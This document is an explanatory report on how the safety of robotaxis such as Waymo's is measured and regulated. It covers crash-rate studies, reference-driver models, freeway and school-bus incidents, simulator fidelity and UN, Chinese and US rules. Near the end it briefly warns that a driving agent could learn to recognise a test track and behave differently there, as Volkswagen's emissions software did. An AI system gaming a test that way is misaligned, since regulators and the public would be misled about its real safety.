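Waymo's own researchers did the analysis. They took the company's crashes from reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires from every operator. They built the human baseline in four steps:

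1. They took police records of passenger vehicles in crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, left out freeways, and divided by the miles people drove there.
2. They counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers belongs in both drivers' records. In 2022, the US had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles.
3. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.
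4. For the first row of the table only, they added crashes that never reach the police, which NHTSA puts at 32 per cent of injury crashes.

If police see only 68 per cent of injury crashes, the fourth step raises the baseline by about 47 per cent. Without that step, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and still shows an 82 per cent reduction.

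Location matters more, because the human baseline for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate hardly differs between the two (0.67 and 0.56). San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of Waymo's miles but 54 per cent of the injury crashes expected at the human baseline rates. If the San Francisco baseline were twice as high as it should be, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 76 per cent.

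The safety gains vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a baseline prediction of 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, about half the predicted 169. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with a predicted 93.

The baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted people, many of them in old cars, which could make driverless cars look safer by comparison. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than these cars and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars of all ages, so newer cars explain very little of the difference. Drunk and distracted drivers belong in the baseline if the question is what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but not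 if the question is how well a car can be driven.

### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. To account for crashes that human drivers don't report, the researchers removed minor robotaxi crashes instead of adding the missing human ones. They read descriptions of 977 incidents that driverless-car companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. After excluding incidents such as scrapes in car parks, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the remaining 736. Of those 159, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

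The human baseline comes from police records and official mileage for the surrounding urban areas, again without freeways.

| | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| All four, injury crashes only | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |

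Allowing for the margin of error, the overall reduction is between 60 and 75 per cent. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in about half a million miles, so it provides almost no evidence. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars in 13 of these crashes, and Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle in only two. Other drivers hitting Waymo's cars from behind probably also explains much of the front-to-rear total in Waymo's data.

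The 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes found by IIHS is close to Waymo's 82, but the two studies use very different human baselines for San Francisco. IIHS puts the human rate there at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71, or roughly 4.6 before the addition for unreported crashes. IIHS averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo weighted its baseline towards the dense districts where its cars drive. Waymo's approach seems fairer in principle, since people crash more in those districts, but it makes the result depend on a statistical adjustment that more than triples the figure an outsider would get from the regional totals. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 75 per cent lower than that of human drivers by the IIHS figures and 90 per cent lower by Waymo's.

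Teoh and colleagues also note that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so it lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. Waymo's airbag figures are a partial check on this, because the airbags in its cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

The study's judgements are independent, but its raw data came from the companies. They supplied the crash descriptions, often with passages blacked out, and Waymo supplied the mileage, because no national rule requires companies to publish it. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", which is a fair reading of both studies.

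### What the data can say about deaths

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. Over 222 billion miles in the same areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of average human drivers would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average in 50 million miles, and a 33 per cent chance (e^(−1.1)) of having none, as Waymo did.

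Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. It has had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, where the baseline predicts about 58. With so few crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent, so the evidence on serious injuries and deaths combined is strong.

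For deaths alone, the comparison with human drivers depends on how many of those three crashes were fatal. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo had none, chance would be a poor explanation, because the probability of so few at the human rate is about 0.2 per cent. If all three were fatal, that probability would be 15 per cent, and chance would remain plausible. Waymo's mileage is also close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if there were no deaths.

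### Modelling a human driver for a single conflict

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports Waymo's claims that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder. The CARLA driving score would apply the same penalty for an impact at either speed, although a car has about eight times as much kinetic energy at 17 miles per hour as at 6.

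Researchers need a model of a good human driver to judge whether one would have done better in a particular conflict, because crash rates can't show this. Waymo's earlier model, NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), represents someone who is never drunk, sleepy or looking at a phone, though no real person drives like that all the time.

Reaction time is the hard part. One traditional approach assigns a fixed delay, such as 1.5 seconds for a sudden intrusion. But *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of experiments with braking lead vehicles in which average reaction times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Differences in the experimental set-up, mainly the gap between the two cars, explained 88 per cent of that variation. It is also often unclear when to start timing the reaction. For example, a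 driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake, and so does not need to react suddenly to its brake lights.

NIEON therefore measures reaction time from the moment events first contradict what the driver expected. Evidence then builds up until the driver changes their mind about what is happening and brakes or swerves. It builds up faster in urgent situations, so the driver reacts sooner. Engström and colleagues fitted the model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which people had marked the surprising moment.

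Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, tested NIEON and Waymo's software in 16 simulated conflicts based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In each, another road user created the danger. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and NIEON prevented 10. A difference of two cases is weak evidence, though the software also produced a lower risk of serious injury in every case. The paper appeared in April 2026, but Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) reported the same percentages, so the results are for software that is at least four years old.

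### The reference driver of June 2026

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, published a fuller model in *Nature Communications*. Three of the seven researchers work at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and four at Waymo. NIEON's theory covers when a driver reacts. The new model also covers what the driver does and how the driver corrects it as the situation changes. It repeats five steps many times in each conflict:

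1. The modelled driver judges distance and speed from how large the other vehicle looks and how fast it is growing. A vehicle of width W at distance d fills an angle of about W/d, which grows at about Wv/d² when the gap closes at speed v. The driver can't detect growth below a threshold. Halving the distance makes the growth four times as fast, so a distant car's braking goes unnoticed for longer.
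2. The model generates many paths that the other vehicle might take. It favours paths that obey traffic rules until the other vehicle starts to break them.
3. It scores the driver's current plan against what the driver wants: no collision, a safe distance, the right lane, a steady speed and no harsh braking or steering. Bad scores add up over time, and a new plan follows only when the total reaches a threshold.
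4. The driver then compares a limited number of new plans and picks the one with the lowest "expected free energy". Here that means, roughly, the plan whose expected outcome is closest to what the driver wants, with some credit for plans that reduce uncertainty.
5. Moving a foot between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

In one run, both cars travel at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the car in front brakes hard. The modelled driver notices after 0.6 seconds, takes another 0.6 seconds to choose a new plan, and begins to slow down 0.2 seconds later, 1.4 seconds after the car in front braked.

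Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, one where the car in front brakes and one where an oncoming car drifts across the road. They then tested it unchanged on a third, where a car turns right into the driver's path without giving way. The model's typical reaction times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

The model also crashes in situations where people do. When the oncoming car headed straight for the driver, most human participants failed to avoid it, and the model collided in 82 per cent of runs. When the model could evaluate ten times as many plans, that fell to 52 per cent. Schumann and colleagues kept the original limit on plans because they wanted to reproduce human behaviour, including its failures.

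Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, for "reference driver", and presents it as a careful and competent human against which to judge its own cars. But the model aims to reproduce what ordinary participants did in a simulator. That is a lower standard than "careful and competent" suggests, at least in the case of the oncoming car, where an agent could match the model and still crash four times out of five.

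The published tests also leave out the Santa Monica type of conflict. Each test has one other vehicle, which never reacts to the driver, and none includes fog or glare. The rule for perceiving growth works only for objects straight ahead, and Schumann and colleagues write that a pedestrian stepping in from the side would need another rule. Waymo says ReD can also represent a driver who anticipates danger and slows down early. That behaviour matters most when a child is behind a parked SUV near a school, but the three comparisons with human data all test reactions to a conflict that has already begun.

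### Dangerous driving that leaves no crash

Neither crash study counts dangerous driving that doesn't result in a crash. Both also exclude freeways, where Waymo had its most serious trouble with regulators in 2026.

Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). In April and May 2026, its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that some drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July. Such a recall usually means a software update, and the cars keep running.

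Eight Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which summarises the company's filing with NHTSA. Waymo then restricted where its cars could go, but three more entered a closed lane on 9 November. On 6 November, another car had tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco.

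California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, finding an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The ban stays until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets and issued another recall, of 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries, so a study of collisions and injuries would have missed them even if it had included freeways.

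Waymo cars also kept illegally passing school buses after the company tried to fix the problem. US drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 occasions on which Waymo cars drove past, once while a pupil was still in the road. At least five came after a November 2025 software update meant to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall that December. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the remedy.

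In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. Because of a software fault, Waymo's cars might detect standing water on faster roads and slow down but not stop. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

One of these faults did cause a collision. In May 2026, a police officer directing traffic signalled by hand for a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped. Passing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the way ahead looked clear, the car drove on without a signal from the officer and collided with another vehicle. The software had recognised the order correctly but did not continue to apply it while the officer was out of view.

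Other companies' cars may have similar problems. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) reports that Morrison described cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and fire engines, and failing to react properly to flashing lights, cones, smoke and fire. He rejected the view that these were rare edge cases and gave developers until the end of July to propose solutions. Crash reports won't record the harm when a robotaxi delays an ambulance, which may be to a patient several streets away.

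Robotaxis have also stopped in large numbers at once. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions cars shutting down during a power cut in San Francisco and disrupting traffic around the city's Fourth of July fireworks. Because the cars in a fleet share software, one unusual event can affect hundreds of them together, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times. A hundred stops in one evening can close the routes that fire engines need and do more harm than a hundred spread over a year, but the rate per mile is the same.

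None of these events has a good human baseline. People also pass school buses and drive around cones, but police records of crashes don't show how often. The incidents are therefore evidence of particular faults and of how well the company repaired them, but they can't show that robotaxis commit these violations more often than people do.

### How the incidents compare with leaderboard scenarios

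The table compares the incidents with the closed-loop benchmarks that use CARLA: its own leaderboard, Bench2Drive, Fail2Drive and Safe2Drive.

| Incident on the road | Nearest benchmark scenario | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Child runs out from behind a parked vehicle | The same situation, in several versions | Tested, without counting impact speed |
| Car enters a closed freeway lane | Roadworks to steer around; a fully blocked road | Partly |
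| Car obstructs an emergency crew | An emergency vehicle approaching from behind; a crash scene to pass | Partly; no smoke, fire or active emergency scene |
| Car passes a school bus with its stop arm out | A stationary bus as an obstacle | Not tested |
| Car drives into floodwater | Rain and wet roads | Not tested |
| Car disobeys an officer's hand signal | None | Not tested |
| Many cars stop at once | None; each run has one ego vehicle | Not tested |

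The roadworks row is the most instructive because the benchmarks include many roadworks and still do not detect the fault. In CARLA, the agent has to get past the cones and continue. On a closed freeway, the right decision may be to take an earlier exit, but leaving the route ends the run on the CARLA leaderboard. The scoring therefore rewards continuing along the route, which was the fault on the freeway.

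Some gaps would be easy to close. For example, a designer could add a stop arm to a bus and a penalty for passing it. The officer's signal is harder to include in tests on short recordings. NAVSIM's input covers only the last 1.5 seconds, so it would leave out an order given ten seconds ago. Testing for a mass stoppage would require a simulation with hundreds of copies of the agent on the same streets.

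Simulation is better for checking a repair, because researchers can rerun the failed scenes before any worker is at risk. Waymo, by contrast, discovered that its summer repair was incomplete when its vehicles were driving on the freeway.

### One company, changing software

Waymo's crash rate pools every driverless mile since the service began, across many software versions, which hides recent changes. If an update doubled the injury crash rate for 10 million miles, which the fleet now drives in weeks, it would add about seven crashes to a total of about 182. The pooled rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles, well within random variation. Rates for shorter periods would show changes sooner, but those periods contain too few crashes for firm conclusions.

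Independent evidence also arrives late. The IIHS study appeared in July 2026, but its data end in December 2024. Waymo drove more than four-fifths of its driverless miles to June 2026 after that date. Teoh and colleagues read every crash description, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow.

The record covers the places and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate. None of the five areas in its analysis gets much snow. The company can withdraw its cars in bad conditions, as it did in Georgia and Texas after the flooding, and its staff give cars remote guidance when the software has low confidence. The crash rate therefore measures the driving agent together with the people and rules around it. That combined performance is what matters to other road users, but the rate is weaker evidence of how the software would perform in a new city or without that support.

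Crash counts are also easy to misread because they tend to rise as a fleet grows. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the rate per million miles was falling. Outsiders can't calculate a rate for most other companies because they publish little or no mileage. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles were in 536 of the 572 driverless-vehicle crashes that California had recorded for 2026 by 19 November, but this share reflects the size of Waymo's fleet more than its safety.

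The good record belongs to a company that is still running its service. Cruise, once Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, took its driverless cars off the road in 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In the IIHS sample, 35 per cent of Cruise's incidents were serious enough that a person might have called the police, compared with 18 per cent of Waymo's. Cruise never released the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate from those incidents. Waymo's results show that a driverless service can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets, but they give no reason to expect the same from a new company's service.

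## Whether simulated results hold on the road, and what regulators require

New driving software has no crash record yet, so a company that wants to release it has to rely on tests, most of them simulated. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead. It can miss a failure that would happen on the road, which the paper calls false confidence, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting a failure that would not happen there. False confidence is more serious because it can put a dangerous car on the road, whereas a false alarm mostly wastes engineers' time.

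### Where a simulator departs from the road

A simulated pass is evidence about a real vehicle only if the simulator gets right whatever decided the outcome. It can go wrong in several places:

- The simulated sensors may show a pedestrian more clearly, or less clearly, than a real camera or lidar would.
- The simulated vehicle may brake or turn differently from the real one.
- Other road users may behave unrealistically, for example by following a script when a human driver would have slowed down.
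- The tests may leave out situations that occur in traffic, or include them in the wrong proportions.

A small error in the vehicle model can reverse a result. Suppose a simulator lets a car brake at 8 m/s² the moment the agent commands it, while the real car manages 7 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds. From 50 km/h, the simulated car stops in 12.1 metres and the real one in 16.6. If a pedestrian is 14 metres ahead when the agent brakes, the simulated car stops in time, but the real car hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h.

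The software in the car can also differ from the software tested in simulation. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study with several companies, describes how developers shrink a neural network to fit the car's computer, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. Results for the full-sized network may not hold for the smaller one, so developers test the smaller one in simulation too. The engineers interviewed also judged a simulator's fidelity by what it was used to test. Crude graphics don't matter when testing a planner that receives exact object positions, but they make a test of driving into low sun nearly useless.

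### The same test in simulation and on a track

The most direct check is to run the same scenario in simulation and with a real car, then compare the outcomes. Published comparisons with full-size cars are scarce. One of the few with clear agreement rates is *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), in which Fremont, Kim and colleagues simulated many variants of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, then staged a selection of them on a test track with a real car and a dummy. The track run was unsafe in 62.5 per cent of the cases that had been unsafe in simulation, and safe in 93.3 per cent of those that had been safe in simulation.

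Those percentages match 5 of 8 runs and 14 of 15. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 24 to 91 per cent for the first and from 68 to almost 100 per cent for the second.

For a capable agent, the rate at which simulated passes hold up matters most, because nearly all its simulated runs are passes:

P(road failure) = P(sim. failure) × P(road failure | sim. failure) + P(sim. pass) × P(road failure | sim. pass)

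If an agent fails 2 per cent of its simulated runs and the 2020 rates apply, it would fail 7.8 per cent of the same runs on a track (0.02 × 0.625 + 0.98 × 0.067). More than four-fifths of those failures would come from scenarios it had passed in simulation. Fixing every simulated failure would still leave a failure rate of more than 6 per cent on the track.

This sets a hard limit on what simulation alone can prove. By the rule of three, developers would have to repeat about 3,000 simulated passes on a track without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such passes would be failures in reality. Few developers could afford that for every type of scenario, so they also need physical reasons to think the simulator is accurate.

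Research has concentrated on improving simulators. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76 per cent try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. Only 61 studies report measures from more than one of four groups: what the sensors register, how the agent behaves, how the vehicle moves and whether the outcome is safe. A study can therefore show that simulated images closely resemble real ones without checking whether a car brakes for the same pedestrian in simulation and on the road.

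Road testing has obstacles besides cost. *DriveE2E* includes no controlled road tests of the agents in its benchmark, because other drivers at a real intersection never repeat their movements exactly and controlling them could endanger people. The agents would also need different sensors and a new link to the steering and brakes. Some researchers use small model cars instead, but failures found in simulation only partly carry over to them, and success with a model car doesn't show that the results would hold for a full-size one. Tests on recorded data are also an unreliable substitute, since they missed most of the worst sensor disturbances in the Volkswagen experiments.

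Vehicle-in-the-loop testing is a compromise between simulation and road testing. A real car drives on an empty track while software inserts virtual pedestrians and vehicles into its sensor data. The tyres, brakes and onboard computer are real, and hitting a virtual pedestrian hurts nobody. But the pedestrians are still simulated images that move as a programmer decided.

### Checking one simulator against another

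Researchers without a test track can at least compare simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as valid only if it recurs in three simulators, on the assumption that a fault in one simulator would not show up in all three.

Keeping only the failures that all three simulators reproduce should remove many false alarms, but it can also discard real failures. If each simulator independently reproduces 80 per cent of the real failures, all three will reproduce only 51 per cent (0.8³). The method also doesn't prevent false confidence when all three simulators omit the same thing, such as headlights reflecting off a wet road.

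*SimFusion* (2026) compares a simulator that takes little compute with a more detailed one. It trains a classifier to predict whether the two simulators will agree, based on a scenario's settings, such as the pedestrian's speed. It also uses the detailed simulator to check reported failures. Engineers could choose track tests in the same way, by predicting where simulation and track are likely to disagree. They would first need enough track runs paired with simulations to train the classifier, and this data is missing.

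### Scenes rebuilt from recordings

Simulators such as AlpaSim and HUGSIM rebuild real streets from recorded drives to narrow the sensor gap. NeuroNCAP did this with neural radiance fields. A newer technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents a street as a very large number of small, translucent, coloured blobs. Software adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until images of the blobs match the recording, and can then render new views.

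*Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests such a simulator with three agents. In open-loop tests, their errors on rendered images were very close to those on the original recordings, so the images were good along the recorded path. When UniAD drove in the simulator, however, its error grew considerably the further ahead it planned. The comparison can't show whether the agent was compounding its own mistakes or the images got worse as it left the recorded path. A safety test depends on what happens off that path, because an agent that swerves or brakes hard is no longer where the camera was.

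The engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* also report trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape. People change shape as they walk, so a method that renders parked cars well may still render pedestrians badly.

A simulator with realistic images can still have unrealistic drivers. In the AlpaSim results of *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot to end-to-end driving, all other road users replay recorded movements without reacting to the agent. NAVSIM's second version addresses a different part of the problem by generating follow-up images that depend on the agent's first plan, so the agent faces some consequences of that plan without driving continuously (*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*).

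A learned simulator, often called a world model, is a neural network that predicts what the cameras will see next from recent images and the agent's action. It can in principle also learn how people respond to the car. But its training data contain very few crashes, so the images it generates after a dangerous manoeuvre are largely guesswork. It could render a pedestrian who fades away as the car gets close, and the agent would pass the test. Guan and colleagues list the validation of world models among the field's open problems.

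### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They cover systems that do all the driving under defined conditions, and leave out driver assistance. The forum put the same requirements into two legal forms, because countries belong to different treaties:

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global technical regulation |
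|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Members include | EU countries, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Effect | Binding on countries that apply it; they recognise each other's approvals | Each country decides whether and how to adopt it |

The regulation is not yet in force. The secretary of the responsible working party expects it to take effect in January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put the date about a month after adoption, but January is more plausible because the 1958 Agreement normally gives countries six months to object to a new regulation.

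According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session reports, the rules rely more on a company's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. The rules set no pass mark comparable to a driving score. Authorities audit how the company finds and handles risks, and the company must support its claims with simulation, track tests and road tests. After release, it must keep monitoring its vehicles and report serious events.

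An authority can also run confirmatory tests. The European Commission's proposed explanation of that rule, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), lets the assessor choose scenarios from the system's description and the claims in its safety case. These tests may also be virtual, provided they stay within the simulator's capabilities.

Automated driving systems must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Companies must explain how they determine that driver's level of safety, but a proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not rank any method above the others. A company could use either crash statistics or a driver model like Waymo's. This flexibility is sensible while the science is unsettled, but it also lets a company choose the comparison that makes its cars look safest.

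### What makes a simulation credible

Under the UN rules, a company must show that its simulator deserves trust before an authority relies on the results. The EU already had such a requirement in its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, which set criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains". Assessors look at five properties:

- capability: what the simulator can represent, and what it leaves out
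- accuracy: how closely its output matches measurements from the real vehicle
- correctness: whether its code and data are sound
- usability: whether the people running it have the necessary training
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the system and conditions under test.

In the braking example, a company could stop the real car from 50 km/h twenty times and compare the stopping distances with the simulator's. A difference of 4.5 metres would clearly show that the simulator is inaccurate. The company could then add the missing delay, lower the braking force and check the corrected simulator against new measurements. Even a perfect match on dry asphalt would give an assessor no reason to trust the simulator's results for ice.

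CARLA's developers could document much of this for their simulator, but one set of documentation can't cover every user, because the accuracy of a simulated braking distance depends on the car being simulated. Most agents on the leaderboard don't correspond to any real car.

### China's standard and the American plans

China helped draft the global rules, and its domestic rules go further. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, published in August 2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human driver within set conditions. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that both must be as safe as a qualified and attentive human doing the same driving. If the human in a Level 3 car doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car must bring itself to the safest state it can.

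The Chinese standard also adds standardised test scenarios to the UN mix of audits and tests, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026). This means every manufacturer faces some of the same situations, which the UN rules alone don't guarantee. According to Xiao Yisi's interview with Sifakis, a draft revision of China's traffic law would make manufacturers and importers responsible for violations committed while the system is driving.

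The United States voted for the global technical regulation, but has no federal standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that votes for the regulation is expected to start its own rule-making, but can decline to adopt the text if it gives reasons in writing. In June 2026, the agency withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles.

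NHTSA now wants to define "behavioral competencies" and a test for each. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements (Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*). This approach suits American law, under which manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet objective standards instead of asking for approval first. The agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

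The work is at an early stage. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million consortium, ASCEND, that will gather data for the standards. If it takes the full three years, its last results will arrive after the agency's deadline. NHTSA had planned to invite public comment on performance tests in October 2026, but Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a round-up from 19 November, does not mention a request for comment on them.

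### A safety case for one claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Two voluntary standards help companies build one for driving. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, describes what the argument must cover. It doesn't prescribe particular tests or pass marks, but it lists many hazards that a company must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. ISO 34502, from 2022, covers the scenarios that supply the evidence. It groups dangers by whether they disturb perception (such as glare), traffic (such as a car cutting in) or control of the vehicle (such as a slippery road). Under this standard, a vehicle should be safe against dangers that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent and careful driver could prevent.

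Take an invented claim: "When a pedestrian steps out from behind a stopped bus in the service area, the car hits them in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases." The argument might look like this:

| Step | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble real encounters | 400 recorded encounters, with walking speeds, distances and light | May contain no child on a scooter |
| The car avoids collisions in the tests | 10,000 simulated runs based on the recordings, without a collision | Only as good as the simulator |
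| The simulator is accurate | 60 of those runs repeated on a track, also without a collision | Too few runs |
| The claim stays true in service | Reports of contacts and hard braking near buses | Every software update may change the result |

Despite the 10,000 simulated runs, the argument fails because there were too few track tests. By the rule of three, 60 track runs without a collision show only that the collision rate is below about 5 per cent. An assessor would find this gap by reading the safety case, but not from a single score of 100.

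The company could run thousands more track tests, or it could make the car slow down to 20 km/h beside stopped buses. With half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², the car would stop in 5 metres instead of 21. The company can measure a stopping distance well with a few track runs, so the argument would depend much less on the simulator. The company would still have to show that the car recognises stopped buses and that pedestrians seldom appear within 5 metres of it.

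### Whether a leaderboard score counts

No official scheme appears to accept a public leaderboard score as proof that a vehicle is safe. The UN approach would probably let a company cite such a score in its safety case, but the company would have to explain what the score shows about its own car on its own routes. A CARLA driving score shows very little about either. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that the leaderboard's method can accept an unsafe agent or reject a safe one.

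Leaderboards could become useful to an assessor if their organisers changed what they test and publish:

- They would have to test the exact software version that a company intends to release, on the car's own computer, with the clock running while it computes.
- Each scenario would need an estimate of how often it occurs in a stated service area.
- Results for each scenario should include impact speed, fault and the number of repeated runs.
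- A sample of the scenarios would have to run on a track as well, with the agreement rate published.
- An independent body would need to keep the test scenarios secret and replace them regularly.

They should also count distinct situations. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a set of 52 scenarios in which only four were really different, because the others varied only in objects that didn't affect the driving. Better statistics alone aren't enough to show that an agent is safe. The private leaderboard that *Lao Siji* was entered in estimates each agent's ability with item response theory, a method from school testing that accounts for some questions being harder than others. That should make the ranking fairer, but the top-ranked agent can still be too dangerous for the road.

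### Fixed tests and company-made cases

Fixed tests let anyone compare the results. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) proposes a "driver licensing test" of 14 basic scenarios. In simulation, the open-source system Autoware.Universe passed six. The scenarios it failed included a vehicle cutting in and a pedestrian crossing the street away from a crosswalk. A regulator can understand such a result without special access to the company, and small companies face the same test as large ones.

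Developers can train for a fixed test, as the leaderboards have shown, or cheat on it. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A driving agent could learn to recognise a test track even if nobody intended it to.

Safety cases can cover dangers that no standard test includes, as well as the particular streets and weather where a company operates. But the company writes the case and chooses the claims, the evidence and often the human benchmark, so two cases may be impossible to compare, and an authority needs considerable expertise to find what is missing. A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official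 2009 review found that the people who prepared the case had largely assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

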